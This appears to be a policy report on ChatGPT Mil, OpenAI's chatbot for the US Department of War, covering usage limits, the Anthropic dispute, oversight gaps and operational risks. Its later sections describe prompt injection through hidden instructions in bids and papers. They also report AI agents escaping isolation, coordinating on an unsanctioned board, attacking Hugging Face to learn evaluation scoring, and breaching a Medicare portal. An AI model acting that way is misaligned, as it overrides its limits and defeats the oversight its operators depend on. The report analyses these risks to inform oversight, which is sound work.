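2. It prioritizes partners that share its values, which in practice means mainly the United States and its allies.
3. It has an obligation to ensure that AI strengthens democratic institutions and does not concentrate power.
4. In national security and law enforcement, AI should support human judgment, and people should remain accountable.

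From these, OpenAI derived a list of uses it will not support. One is mass domestic surveillance, which it defines as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring and a few related abuses, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. OpenAI also rules out systems that make high-stakes decisions about individuals, or decisions to use force, without appropriate human judgment. The last is using AI to evade the law or oversight, including to facilitate war crimes.

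Many of these limits depend on how someone interprets a qualifying word such as "unauthorized" or "appropriate". OpenAI says it will have a set process for these decisions and compares them to case law, with each one guiding later ones. It promises to share these precedents "with the company" but not with the public, although it will announce changes to the principles. Outsiders may therefore see the rules without learning how OpenAI has interpreted them.

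OpenAI is more precise about human judgment, which it says must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It says reviewers can be in charge in name only if they defer to the machine, lack the time to check it, or are unable to understand what it is doing and step in. Where those risks are significant, OpenAI says it should help its partners understand them and design tools that make it practical to review a system's work or shut it off.

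This could matter even in an office. Suppose an officer has one afternoon to sign 60 recommendations on whether to keep or discharge people, all drafted by ChatGPT Mil. The officer formally makes every decision, but nobody has had time to read the files. ChatGPT Mil's cited search results would make some claims easier to check, but the officer would have no more time to check them.

Training also affects how well people judge a chatbot's work. In April, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said no large language model is foolproof, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI*. Baker called for educating "a generation of analysts, of service members, of Foreign Service officers" to keep applying their own judgment. By June, few GenAI.mil users had signed up for its introductory course.

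The principles do not rule out combat uses. OpenAI wrote that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed", and it did not generally exclude offensive operations or intelligence work. People must make informed decisions in advance about what kind of target a system may engage, where, for how long and under what constraints, but they do not have to approve each action it takes. Systems that automate substantial parts of targeting get "heightened scrutiny", which covers how close they are to the use of force and whether people can manage them effectively.

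The principles alone would not prevent the department from using ChatGPT Mil to support an attack. The ban on classified data is a bigger obstacle, and so is the stated wish of officials on both sides to keep GenAI.mil's models out of combat.

### The launch statement

On the day ChatGPT Mil launched, Joe Larson, OpenAI's vice president and head of government, said in a statement to DefenseScoop that the integration was "grounded in our national security principles." He said it paired powerful tools with "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions."

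The statement makes it harder for OpenAI to argue later that the principles were never meant for an office chatbot. But Larson did not name a safeguard or explain how anyone would check that human judgment was meaningful. The Department of War did not mention the principles, model safeguards or refusals in its launch announcement. NOTUS pointed out that the announcement also left open whether the limits in OpenAI's separate Pentagon agreement applied to ChatGPT Mil.

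OpenAI's principles may not require much monitoring of ChatGPT Mil. OpenAI wrote that government officials should be able to oversee high-risk deployments, with audit logs, classifiers that detect misuse or other technical tools added "where the risk warrants". It has not said how risky it considers ChatGPT Mil. If it considers summarizing travel rules low-risk, it could leave out those tools and still follow its principles.

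### Help for oversight bodies

Thirteen days before the launch, OpenAI announced a program for the public bodies that oversee national security agencies. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for OpenAI's products. The company also planned to test tools over the following year that would let authorized reviewers examine the records behind an AI-assisted decision, including what people asked and how the AI replied. The oversight bodies, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings.

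Three ideas guide the program: AI should strengthen human and institutional judgment without replacing it, authorized reviewers should be able to trace how a government used AI, and oversight bodies should use AI themselves. OpenAI argues that small teams working by hand cannot keep up with systems that operate at machine speed.

Such a tool would suit ChatGPT Mil well. For example, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog) investigating a contract award could use it to check whether an official had asked the chatbot to compare the bids and then copied its answer. OpenAI's announcement does not mention ChatGPT Mil or name a participating institution, so there is no sign yet that anyone will use the tools on the chatbot.

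OpenAI said it would judge progress by whether reviewers can do their jobs better and whether the public has "stronger reasons to trust" government AI. Those are sensible goals, but OpenAI set no measurable targets for them. Part of the $5 million is credit for OpenAI's own services, which could bring in customers as well as improve oversight.

### A narrow job on a closed platform

The best argument for calling ChatGPT Mil "safety-forward" is that its intended use is narrow. It handles unclassified documents for people who identify themselves with a smart card, and its data stay in a government cloud. At launch it had no announced tools for operating other software, so a person would usually have to act on a mistake before it affected anything. Albergotti noted in February that ChatGPT's lack of clearance for top secret work could be a practical barrier to many military uses.

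ChatGPT Mil may also draw staff away from riskier tools. NOTUS reported that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency warned in June about leaks through "shadow AI", AI tools that people use at work without approval.

But most of these protections come from the department's platform and rules. Gemini and Grok run on the same website, behind the same login and with the same accreditation. If a narrow, unclassified job is enough to make a chatbot "safety-forward", the label fits Gemini and Grok just as well. To justify using the label for its own approach, OpenAI would need to show what its safeguards add.

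### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Critics object that the public has to take OpenAI's word for those safeguards. In March, The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company had released only "snippets" of its classified agreement, which left people to trust Altman and the government. The outlet later obtained documents through its lawsuit, but the government had blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section. Evans told The Intercept that OpenAI's tools refuse uses that cross the company's announced limits, but outsiders would need access to the military versions to test that claim.

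Besides secrecy, Khlaaf objects to what she sees as a conflict of interest in the 2025 contracts, which called for AI companies to help the department forecast the risks of their own products. Khlaaf wants independent assessments, and says the companies' forecasts so far have had little evidence and have focused on speculative dangers. Khlaaf also pointed to recent disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. Those models were working semi-autonomously, so the incidents are a poor guide to how a chatbot for memos will behave, but they are more relevant to whether a company's own account of its safeguards is enough.

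Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a filter's exact settings would help people get around it. But OpenAI could name the body that runs ChatGPT Mil's filters, or give refusal rates for broad types of request, with much less risk.

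## Which military uses are allowed, and who can enforce the limits?

OpenAI has said it supports "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, so the main limits on ChatGPT Mil are the law and the department's own policies. The company also has red lines on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions. The only contract language it has published on these red lines comes from a separate agreement for classified networks, and no public document shows that it also covers ChatGPT Mil. The department is better placed than OpenAI to notice misuse of the chatbot, and OpenAI's strongest remedy would be to stop supplying it.

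### "All lawful uses"

AI companies usually attach usage policies to their products, and these policies can forbid uses that the law allows. The "all lawful uses" standard rules out such limits.

Hegseth made this a general requirement. In the AI strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The deadline passed on 8 July, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT Mil launched, so its contract should contain the "any lawful use" language if officials followed the order.

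The law still prohibits many military uses, whatever an AI company puts in its terms. The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order to wiretap people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The Posse Comitatus Act keeps the military out of most civilian policing, and the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

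The limits do not ban autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Pentagon's main policy on these weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testing but does not require a person to approve every shot.

The directive is department policy, not law, so the department can change it without asking Congress. Hegseth's strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster use of AI. It does not mention Directive 3000.09, and it is unclear whether the board could waive any part of the directive.

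The department's own lawyers normally decide first whether a use is lawful. A court may later disagree, but only if someone with the right to sue finds out about the use.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with GenAI.mil. In the fall of 2025 they discussed putting Claude on the platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

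Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic also argued that AI enables surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an analyst might need weeks to piece together one person's movements and friendships from scattered records, while a model could do it for thousands of people. The company also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

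The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of GenAI.mil, later said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time when it needed an exception, but a commander might not have time to do that in a crisis.

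Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. Thayer argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it keeps control over the lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". That afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The law behind the label, as Congress wrote it in 2010, covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive government system.

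Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for it on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin also pointed to an email about the draft contract between the two sides. Michael sent it to Amodei on 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic hostile in a memo, and wrote, "I think we are very close here." But Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

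### What has happened since August

The Pentagon did not lift the label. On 3 September Michael wrote that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

It could point to a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had challenged that designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost two to one on 25 September. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. The majority decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating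 AI.

The two courts also emphasized different facts. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin treated Anthropic's military usage policy as a purely contractual limit that the company could not enforce technically. Both can be right, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a request that the contract allows. Lin discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which happened because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

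Lawyers have criticized the appeals court's reasoning. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest lawmakers had other threats in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the September ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in force.

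### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day the department's talks with Anthropic collapsed, and described it publicly the next day. OpenAI said it wanted to reduce tension between the department and AI companies. It asked the department to offer its competitors the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

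The contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", with some limits. Those limits are narrower in places than the red lines OpenAI announced alongside them:

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract language rules out |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information and, since 2 March, intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals |
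| No directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing such weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules |

The red line on weapons has no exceptions, but the contract clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. The clause could therefore cover less if the department relaxed its policy.

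OpenAI said that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when the two sides signed it, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this best for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date (25 January 2023). But it cites the directive for its testing requirement, and the clause on human control has no date. OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract, and the full text may settle the question.

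On 2 March, after further talks, OpenAI and the department added language that rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons or nationals, including with personal data bought from companies. Covering purchased data closes an important gap, because data brokers sell records that the government might otherwise need a warrant to get. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

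The added language uses the words "deliberate" and "intentionally", so it does not cover a case that worried Anthropic, in which a model accidentally gathers more information about Americans than anyone asked for. It also does not clearly protect foreign visitors to the United States, who are usually not "US persons".

OpenAI supports these terms with technical limits. It offers the models only through the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. It also runs the safety systems itself, and its security-cleared engineers work with the government.

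The table compares that deployment with ChatGPT Mil.

| | ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI's classified deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Unclassified, up to Impact Level 5 | Classified |
| Permitted uses | "All lawful uses", in OpenAI's words; the department lists office work | "All lawful purposes", with limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions |
| Military intelligence agencies | No announced exclusion | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement |
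| Who runs the safeguards | Not public | OpenAI |
| Is the contract text public? | No | Only in part |

### Do the red lines bind ChatGPT Mil?

The red lines probably apply to ChatGPT Mil as company policy. OpenAI wrote that they "guide our work with the DoW", without limiting this to classified systems. Its July principles, which contain similar limits, also cover the GenAI.mil project.

Company policy binds the department only if the contract includes it, and the available evidence doesn't establish whether the GenAI.mil contract does. In February, OpenAI described its GenAI.mil agreement as a separate one that covers only unclassified use on that platform. In its May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the red lines "are included in our agreement with the DOW". But the letter linked to the company's post about the classified deal, so OpenAI may have meant only that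 agreement.

The answer could matter if the department wanted to use ChatGPT Mil for something that is legal but crosses a red line. If the contract contains that red line, OpenAI could object that the department was breaching the contract. If the contract permits all lawful uses without further limits, the department would be within its rights. The model might still refuse the request, but the department could then complain that the product didn't do what it had paid for.

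The surveillance limit is probably the most relevant to an office chatbot. At launch, ChatGPT Mil had no announced tools for directing weapons, but personnel can now give it many kinds of personal data.

### A supply plan for an operation

None of OpenAI's red lines would prohibit a logistics officer at a combatant command from using ChatGPT Mil to plan how to move fuel, spare parts and ammunition to a port before an air operation that the department's lawyers have approved. A person would review the plan, and the chatbot would not be controlling a weapon or watching Americans.

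Anthropic's two limits would not have forbidden it either. The company's usage policy for the department even allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

The rule on classified data is more of an obstacle. The date and destination of a real operation are likely to be classified, so the officer would have to draft the full plan on a classified network. ChatGPT Mil could still produce a blank template or work out how many trucks a given load needs. Even then, the officer would have to be careful, because details that are harmless separately can reveal an operation when combined.

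It is unclear whether officials' stated wish to keep GenAI.mil's models out of combat would cover supply work at all.

If the operation's legality were in doubt, the officer and OpenAI would both depend on the department's legal judgment. A supplier could also get into trouble for asking questions. One of Michael's complaints against Anthropic was that one of its executives, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

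### Files about named Americans

Suppose a personnel office uploads 60 evaluations of its civilian employees and asks for a summary of each. This is ordinary office work, not surveillance, and the platform's newer rules permit it as long as the office removes any health records. The red line on high-stakes decisions would become relevant if managers dismissed people based on the summaries without reading the files.

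A security office on another base is worried about protests at its gate. It buys phone location records from a data broker, adds social media posts, and uploads files on 200 local residents. It asks ChatGPT Mil who knows whom and who is likely to attend the next protest.

The 2 March language would rule this out in the classified deployment, because the office is deliberately monitoring Americans with purchased data. No published contract language rules it out on ChatGPT Mil, so whether the office could do it there would depend on the law, the department's own rules for collecting information about Americans, and whether the model refused. The law is less settled for data the government buys than for data it seizes.

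An automatic filter would struggle to tell the two offices apart. Both upload names, dates and remarks about people's behavior, and both ask for summaries. A filter could flag the word "protest", but it would also flag a public affairs officer summarizing the local news. To judge whether the security office was acting lawfully, a reviewer would need to know what authority it had and why it wanted the files. The office might not mention either in the prompt.

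### Objections and replies

Anthropic's basic objection is that a legal use can still be dangerous, especially where the law is older than the technology. The Pentagon replies that elected leaders should settle such questions. In the post announcing the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

This argument has merit, because a company answers to its owners and can change its policies whenever it likes, and the public cannot vote it out. But allowing "all lawful uses" also lets the executive branch interpret the law for itself, often in secret, and Congress may take years to pass laws on a new technology.

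In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 criticized the wording of the classified agreement because it cites Directive 3000.09 only for rigorous testing of autonomous weapons and does not forbid them. OpenAI replies that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, which the deal does not allow.

The blogger is right about the text, and OpenAI's reply has a weakness. Cloud-only deployment keeps OpenAI's models off a drone that has lost its connection, but a weapon with a working link could in principle receive instructions from a model in a data center. OpenAI's own filters and staff would have to catch that use.

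The same blogger objected that the department could use AI to identify and track citizens as long as people approved any final action. The 2 March language addresses much of this objection because it prohibits deliberate tracking even if a person approves the final action.

Amodei was harsher, calling the promised safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff on the day of OpenAI's deal. The Information later published the memo. OpenAI maintains that its deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's, because it does not rely mainly on a usage policy.

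Lin's findings support part of OpenAI's argument. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means of stopping uses its policy banned. OpenAI's approach should be stronger if its safety stack works as described. But both companies were competing for the same customer, and outsiders cannot test the classified system.

Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI in 2026 about the company's human rights policies on military uses of generative AI. OpenAI replied that AI use in conflict is increasingly unavoidable, so the focus should be on limiting harm and upholding legal and human rights standards. It cited its ban on using its services for war crimes, torture and other illegal acts, and said it did not rely on contract restrictions alone.

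The letter is less specific about what would happen if those protections failed. If OpenAI finds a violation, it "will work with the Department to remediate" it. OpenAI did not promise to tell Congress, the public or the people affected about violations.

### Who could detect a breach

OpenAI says that on classified networks it can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running its own classifiers. Even there, it would see only what passes through its systems, so it might not know if an analyst copied a harmless-looking summary into a targeting program.

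It is unclear whether OpenAI can see even that much on ChatGPT Mil. Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users had a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If ChatGPT Mil works similarly, OpenAI would have to rely on the department or a whistleblower to learn of a breach.

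The department has much better access because it knows who is logged in and can search the stored data itself. A supervisor or inspector general could therefore trace a suspicious summary to the person who requested it. That would work well against a clerk who broke the rules, but less well if senior officials had approved the use, because investigators would then have to challenge their own leadership.

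The people named in uploaded files are the least likely to find out about the upload. A resident named in the security office's files, for example, would probably have no reason to suspect it.

### What could happen after a breach

The department can discipline a user. Congress can hold hearings or change the law. Someone whose rights the department violated could sue, but would first need evidence, which might exist only in the department's own records.

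OpenAI has fewer ways to enforce the limits. It wrote that it could terminate the classified contract if the department broke the terms, but that it did not expect this to happen. Whether it has the same right over ChatGPT Mil depends on a contract that no one outside has seen.

Ending the service because of one office's conduct would take the tool away from up to 3 million people. It might also put little pressure on the department, which could send those users to Gemini or Grok instead.

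The department might also retaliate. In February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he could force it to supply Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private companies for national defense. He carried out his other threat, the supply chain designation.

The September ruling makes that threat more credible for other suppliers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned that the decision widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that US companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply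 Risk Ban*.

Unlike Anthropic, which refused a new contract term, OpenAI would be enforcing a term that the department had already signed. Thayer, who defended the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But Hegseth labeled Anthropic a risk even though Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

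## What risks remain if the data stay secure?

Even if the data stay secure, ChatGPT Mil can put errors into documents that other people rely on, and a busy reviewer can approve those documents without reading them. Text hidden in an uploaded file can also influence what the chatbot writes. ChatGPT Mil launched with no announced ability to act on its own, although other tools on GenAI.mil include agents. Federal auditors have criticized the department's wider oversight of AI, but no published audit appears to have examined GenAI.mil itself.

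### Errors that spread from one document to the next

A language model can invent a figure or a regulation, but in office work it can do as much damage by leaving something out. For example, a leave policy might allow 30 days' absence except for people under investigation. A summary that omits the exception would read just as well, and a reader who has not seen the policy would have no reason to suspect a gap.

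The mistake can then spread to other documents. For example, a base might copy the summary into its guide for new arrivals, and another office might upload that guide to a project in ChatGPT Mil. When someone in that office asks about leave, the chatbot answers from the guide. The rule then looks well established because the summary, the guide and the answer agree, even though all three repeat the same omission.

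Neither OpenAI nor the department has published an error rate for ChatGPT Mil, so the nearest evidence comes from older tests of similar tools. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions. These products search a legal collection and cite documents from it, much as ChatGPT Mil's offline search seems to do. They gave a false answer or cited a source that did not support the answer between 17 and 33 percent of the time.

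*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) describes a larger test. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT and three other assistants gave to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 percent, and major inaccuracies affected 20 percent.

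ChatGPT Mil's error rate is probably lower than these. The models tested were older than GPT-5.4 Terra, and summarizing a short memo is easier than researching case law or following the news. But even a low rate matters on a platform this large. If half a million people each relied on one answer a day, and 1 percent of those answers contained a serious error, the department would be relying on 5,000 seriously flawed answers a day.

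Citations make claims easier to check, but a cited paragraph can exist without supporting the claim, and readers have to open it to find out. Citations also don't reveal omissions, such as an exception the summary left out. Someone still has to read the original if others will rely on the summary.

The department could measure how often each chatbot makes such mistakes. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reported that the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had asked companies for a common way to test AI systems from different suppliers. An evaluation harness is software that gives each model the same tasks and scores the results. If the tasks included real military paperwork, the scores would be more useful to a clerk than figures from law or journalism.

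### Approving what nobody has read

The Marine Corps makes its users responsible for checking the GenAI.mil output they use. That works only if they have time to check it and are willing to reject it. Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these systems can be "quite unreliable" and that there is "a risk of overconfidence in them".

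An experiment with doctors measured that risk directly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for a randomly chosen half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the others.

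The sample was small, and diagnosing patients differs from reviewing paperwork. But the doctors had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including judging its output. The introductory GenAI.mil course that Emil Michael described in June lasted one hour, and most users had not taken it.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar effect in office work. Management consultants had to solve a business problem whose correct answer depended on details in interview notes as well as a spreadsheet. About 84 percent of those working without AI got it right, compared with 60 to 70 percent of those using GPT-4, which tended to give a persuasive wrong answer. GPT-4 is now old, but people can still find a well-written argument more convincing than it deserves.

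The same problem can arise in contract review. A contracting officer might receive five 80-page bids and ask ChatGPT Mil for a ten-page comparison. At two minutes a page, reading all the bids would take more than 13 hours, while reading the comparison would take 20 minutes. If the chatbot overlooks a condition on page 61 of the cheapest bid, an officer with a deadline that afternoon is unlikely to find it. The tool saves most of its time by sparing the officer from reading the bids, but that reading is how the officer would have caught the mistake. The AI-drafted reports to Congress that officials have praised could have the same problem.

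The officer could write down a preliminary ranking before opening the comparison, or read the likely winner's bid in full. Managers could occasionally put a known mistake into a draft to see whether reviewers catch it. This test would show whether reviewers exercise the meaningful human judgment that OpenAI's principles require, and it would cost less than discovering the problem after an award.

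A company that loses a bid for a defense contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the department, and the protest can force officials to explain their decision. A sergeant passed over for promotion may have a way to appeal, but may never learn that a chatbot summarized the file and left out a commendation. Personnel offices therefore have more reason than contracting offices to keep a record of how they used the tool, and to let people see and correct the summaries written about them.

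### Hidden instructions in an uploaded file

Someone can deliberately cause errors by putting instructions to the model in a document, a technique called prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives both the user's request and the file's contents as text, and it has no completely reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should analyze. A person reading the document normally may not see the inserted text.

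Level 5 security offers little protection against instructions hidden in files, because an attacker doesn't have to break in. The military receives files from bidders, contractors, job applicants and members of the public every day, and authorized employees upload them for legitimate reasons. A bidder could hide an instruction in its bid for the chatbot to describe the company's safety record favorably. If a contracting officer then used the chatbot to compare bids, the comparison would look normal, and the officer would have no obvious reason to doubt it.

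Researchers have already tried this on one another. Nikkei Asia (2025), in *'Positive review only': Researchers hide AI prompts in papers*, found hidden instructions in 17 draft papers from researchers at 14 institutions. The instructions told any AI tool a reviewer might use to give the paper a favorable review. Nikkei's count shows that people will try the trick when something is at stake, but it doesn't measure how often the trick works.

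AI developers train their models to ignore commands inside files and add filters that look for suspicious text, but neither method stops every attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be fully solved, because current models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. It advised organizations to limit what a compromised system could do.

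By that measure, a chatbot that only writes text is fairly safe. The worst result is usually a misleading answer, which a person can still reject. An assistant connected to email or databases could be made to send information to an outsider or change a record. In June 2025, the security company Aim Labs disclosed a flaw of this kind it had found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The flaw could have exposed a company's internal data, but Microsoft fixed it.

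The National Security Agency's tests of GenAI.mil may include hostile files, but the former defense official who described the tests to Nextgov did not mention any. Neither OpenAI nor the department has published test results for ChatGPT Mil. In the meantime, an office could convert bids from outside companies to plain text and check them before uploading them. It could also refuse to count a chatbot's ranking as a score. The risk of being caught may be the best deterrent to bidders hiding instructions in their files.

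### From answering questions to taking action

An AI agent with access to an official record might enter a mistake before anyone notices it, because the agent acts without a person approving each step. A clerk using a chatbot has time to spot the mistake before copying it into the record.

ChatGPT Mil had no announced agent functions at launch. Its closest feature to an agent is custom GPTs, which the public version of ChatGPT has allowed to connect to outside services. The Department of War did not mention such connections when it announced the product.

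Personnel were building agents on GenAI.mil months before ChatGPT Mil became available there. If the Army contracting brigade's drafting and reviewing agents run on the same model, the reviewer may miss the mistakes the drafter is most likely to make.

In August, OpenAI warned that AI can act "at speed and scale" on missing or outdated context, or on badly set objectives, spreading mistakes before people can detect them manually. A much more serious example involving OpenAI's own agents had already occurred by then.

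In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without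 safeguards* (2026).

None of these incidents involved ChatGPT Mil. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to the environment around a model than to how an office chatbot behaves. OpenAI had meant to isolate those agents, and the isolation failed. The NSA's search for ways a model might escape will matter more if the department lets ChatGPT Mil run code or operate other programs. In that case, checking the chat-only version would not be enough.

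The department launched ChatGPT Mil the same month METR published its findings, and has announced no changes to GenAI.mil in response to the incidents. If it adds agents to ChatGPT Mil, it could start with ones that can read records but not alter them, then require a person's approval before an agent sends a message, spends money or deletes a file. These restrictions would slow the agents somewhat but limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, which are much more likely than a coordinated attack.

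### Auditors, Congress and outside experts

The Pentagon's inspector general has reviewed the CDAO, the office behind GenAI.mil, but does not appear to have published anything on the platform itself. In November 2024, the inspector general found that the CDAO was overdue in writing an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the Defense Department's AI strategy. The delay had left the CDAO's role unclear and caused confusion with the department's chief information office.

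On 29 June 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General announced that it would check whether officials had acted on its open recommendations, including those from the 2024 evaluation. Its memo, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), does not mention GenAI.mil. The office can also examine a single AI system. In September 2025, it announced an evaluation of how the military uses AI to screen recruits' medical histories (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025).

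The most recent outside review is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. It covers Responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The CDAO is responsible for both overseeing this work and speeding up the use of AI across the department. The office counts GenAI.mil among its achievements, so it promotes a platform that it is also supposed to watch for problems.

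By February 2026, the office had filled three of the 10 positions authorized for its Responsible AI staff, who watch for problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news site's account of GAO's findings. Officials doubted they would fill the rest during a reorganization. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI.

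GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO cautioned that the 10 cases do not represent the whole department. The survey is evidence of weak oversight in some offices, but it ended in August 2025, almost four months before GenAI.mil opened, so it does not show a fault in ChatGPT Mil.

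GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but both recommendations were still open in late October. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO found that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from their purchases, such as which testing requirements or data rights terms had worked. The department is also exempt from submitting an inventory of its AI uses, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI, so outsiders cannot rely on one to see where it uses chatbots.

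Questions from Congress have mostly concerned combat and surveillance. In March, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released a letter asking AI companies which models they had supplied to the Pentagon and on what kinds of networks. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth about agreements with eight companies for classified work. She asked how the department chooses a model for a task and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models, and both questions also apply to GenAI.mil. She also objected that the department had cited only usage as evidence of success.

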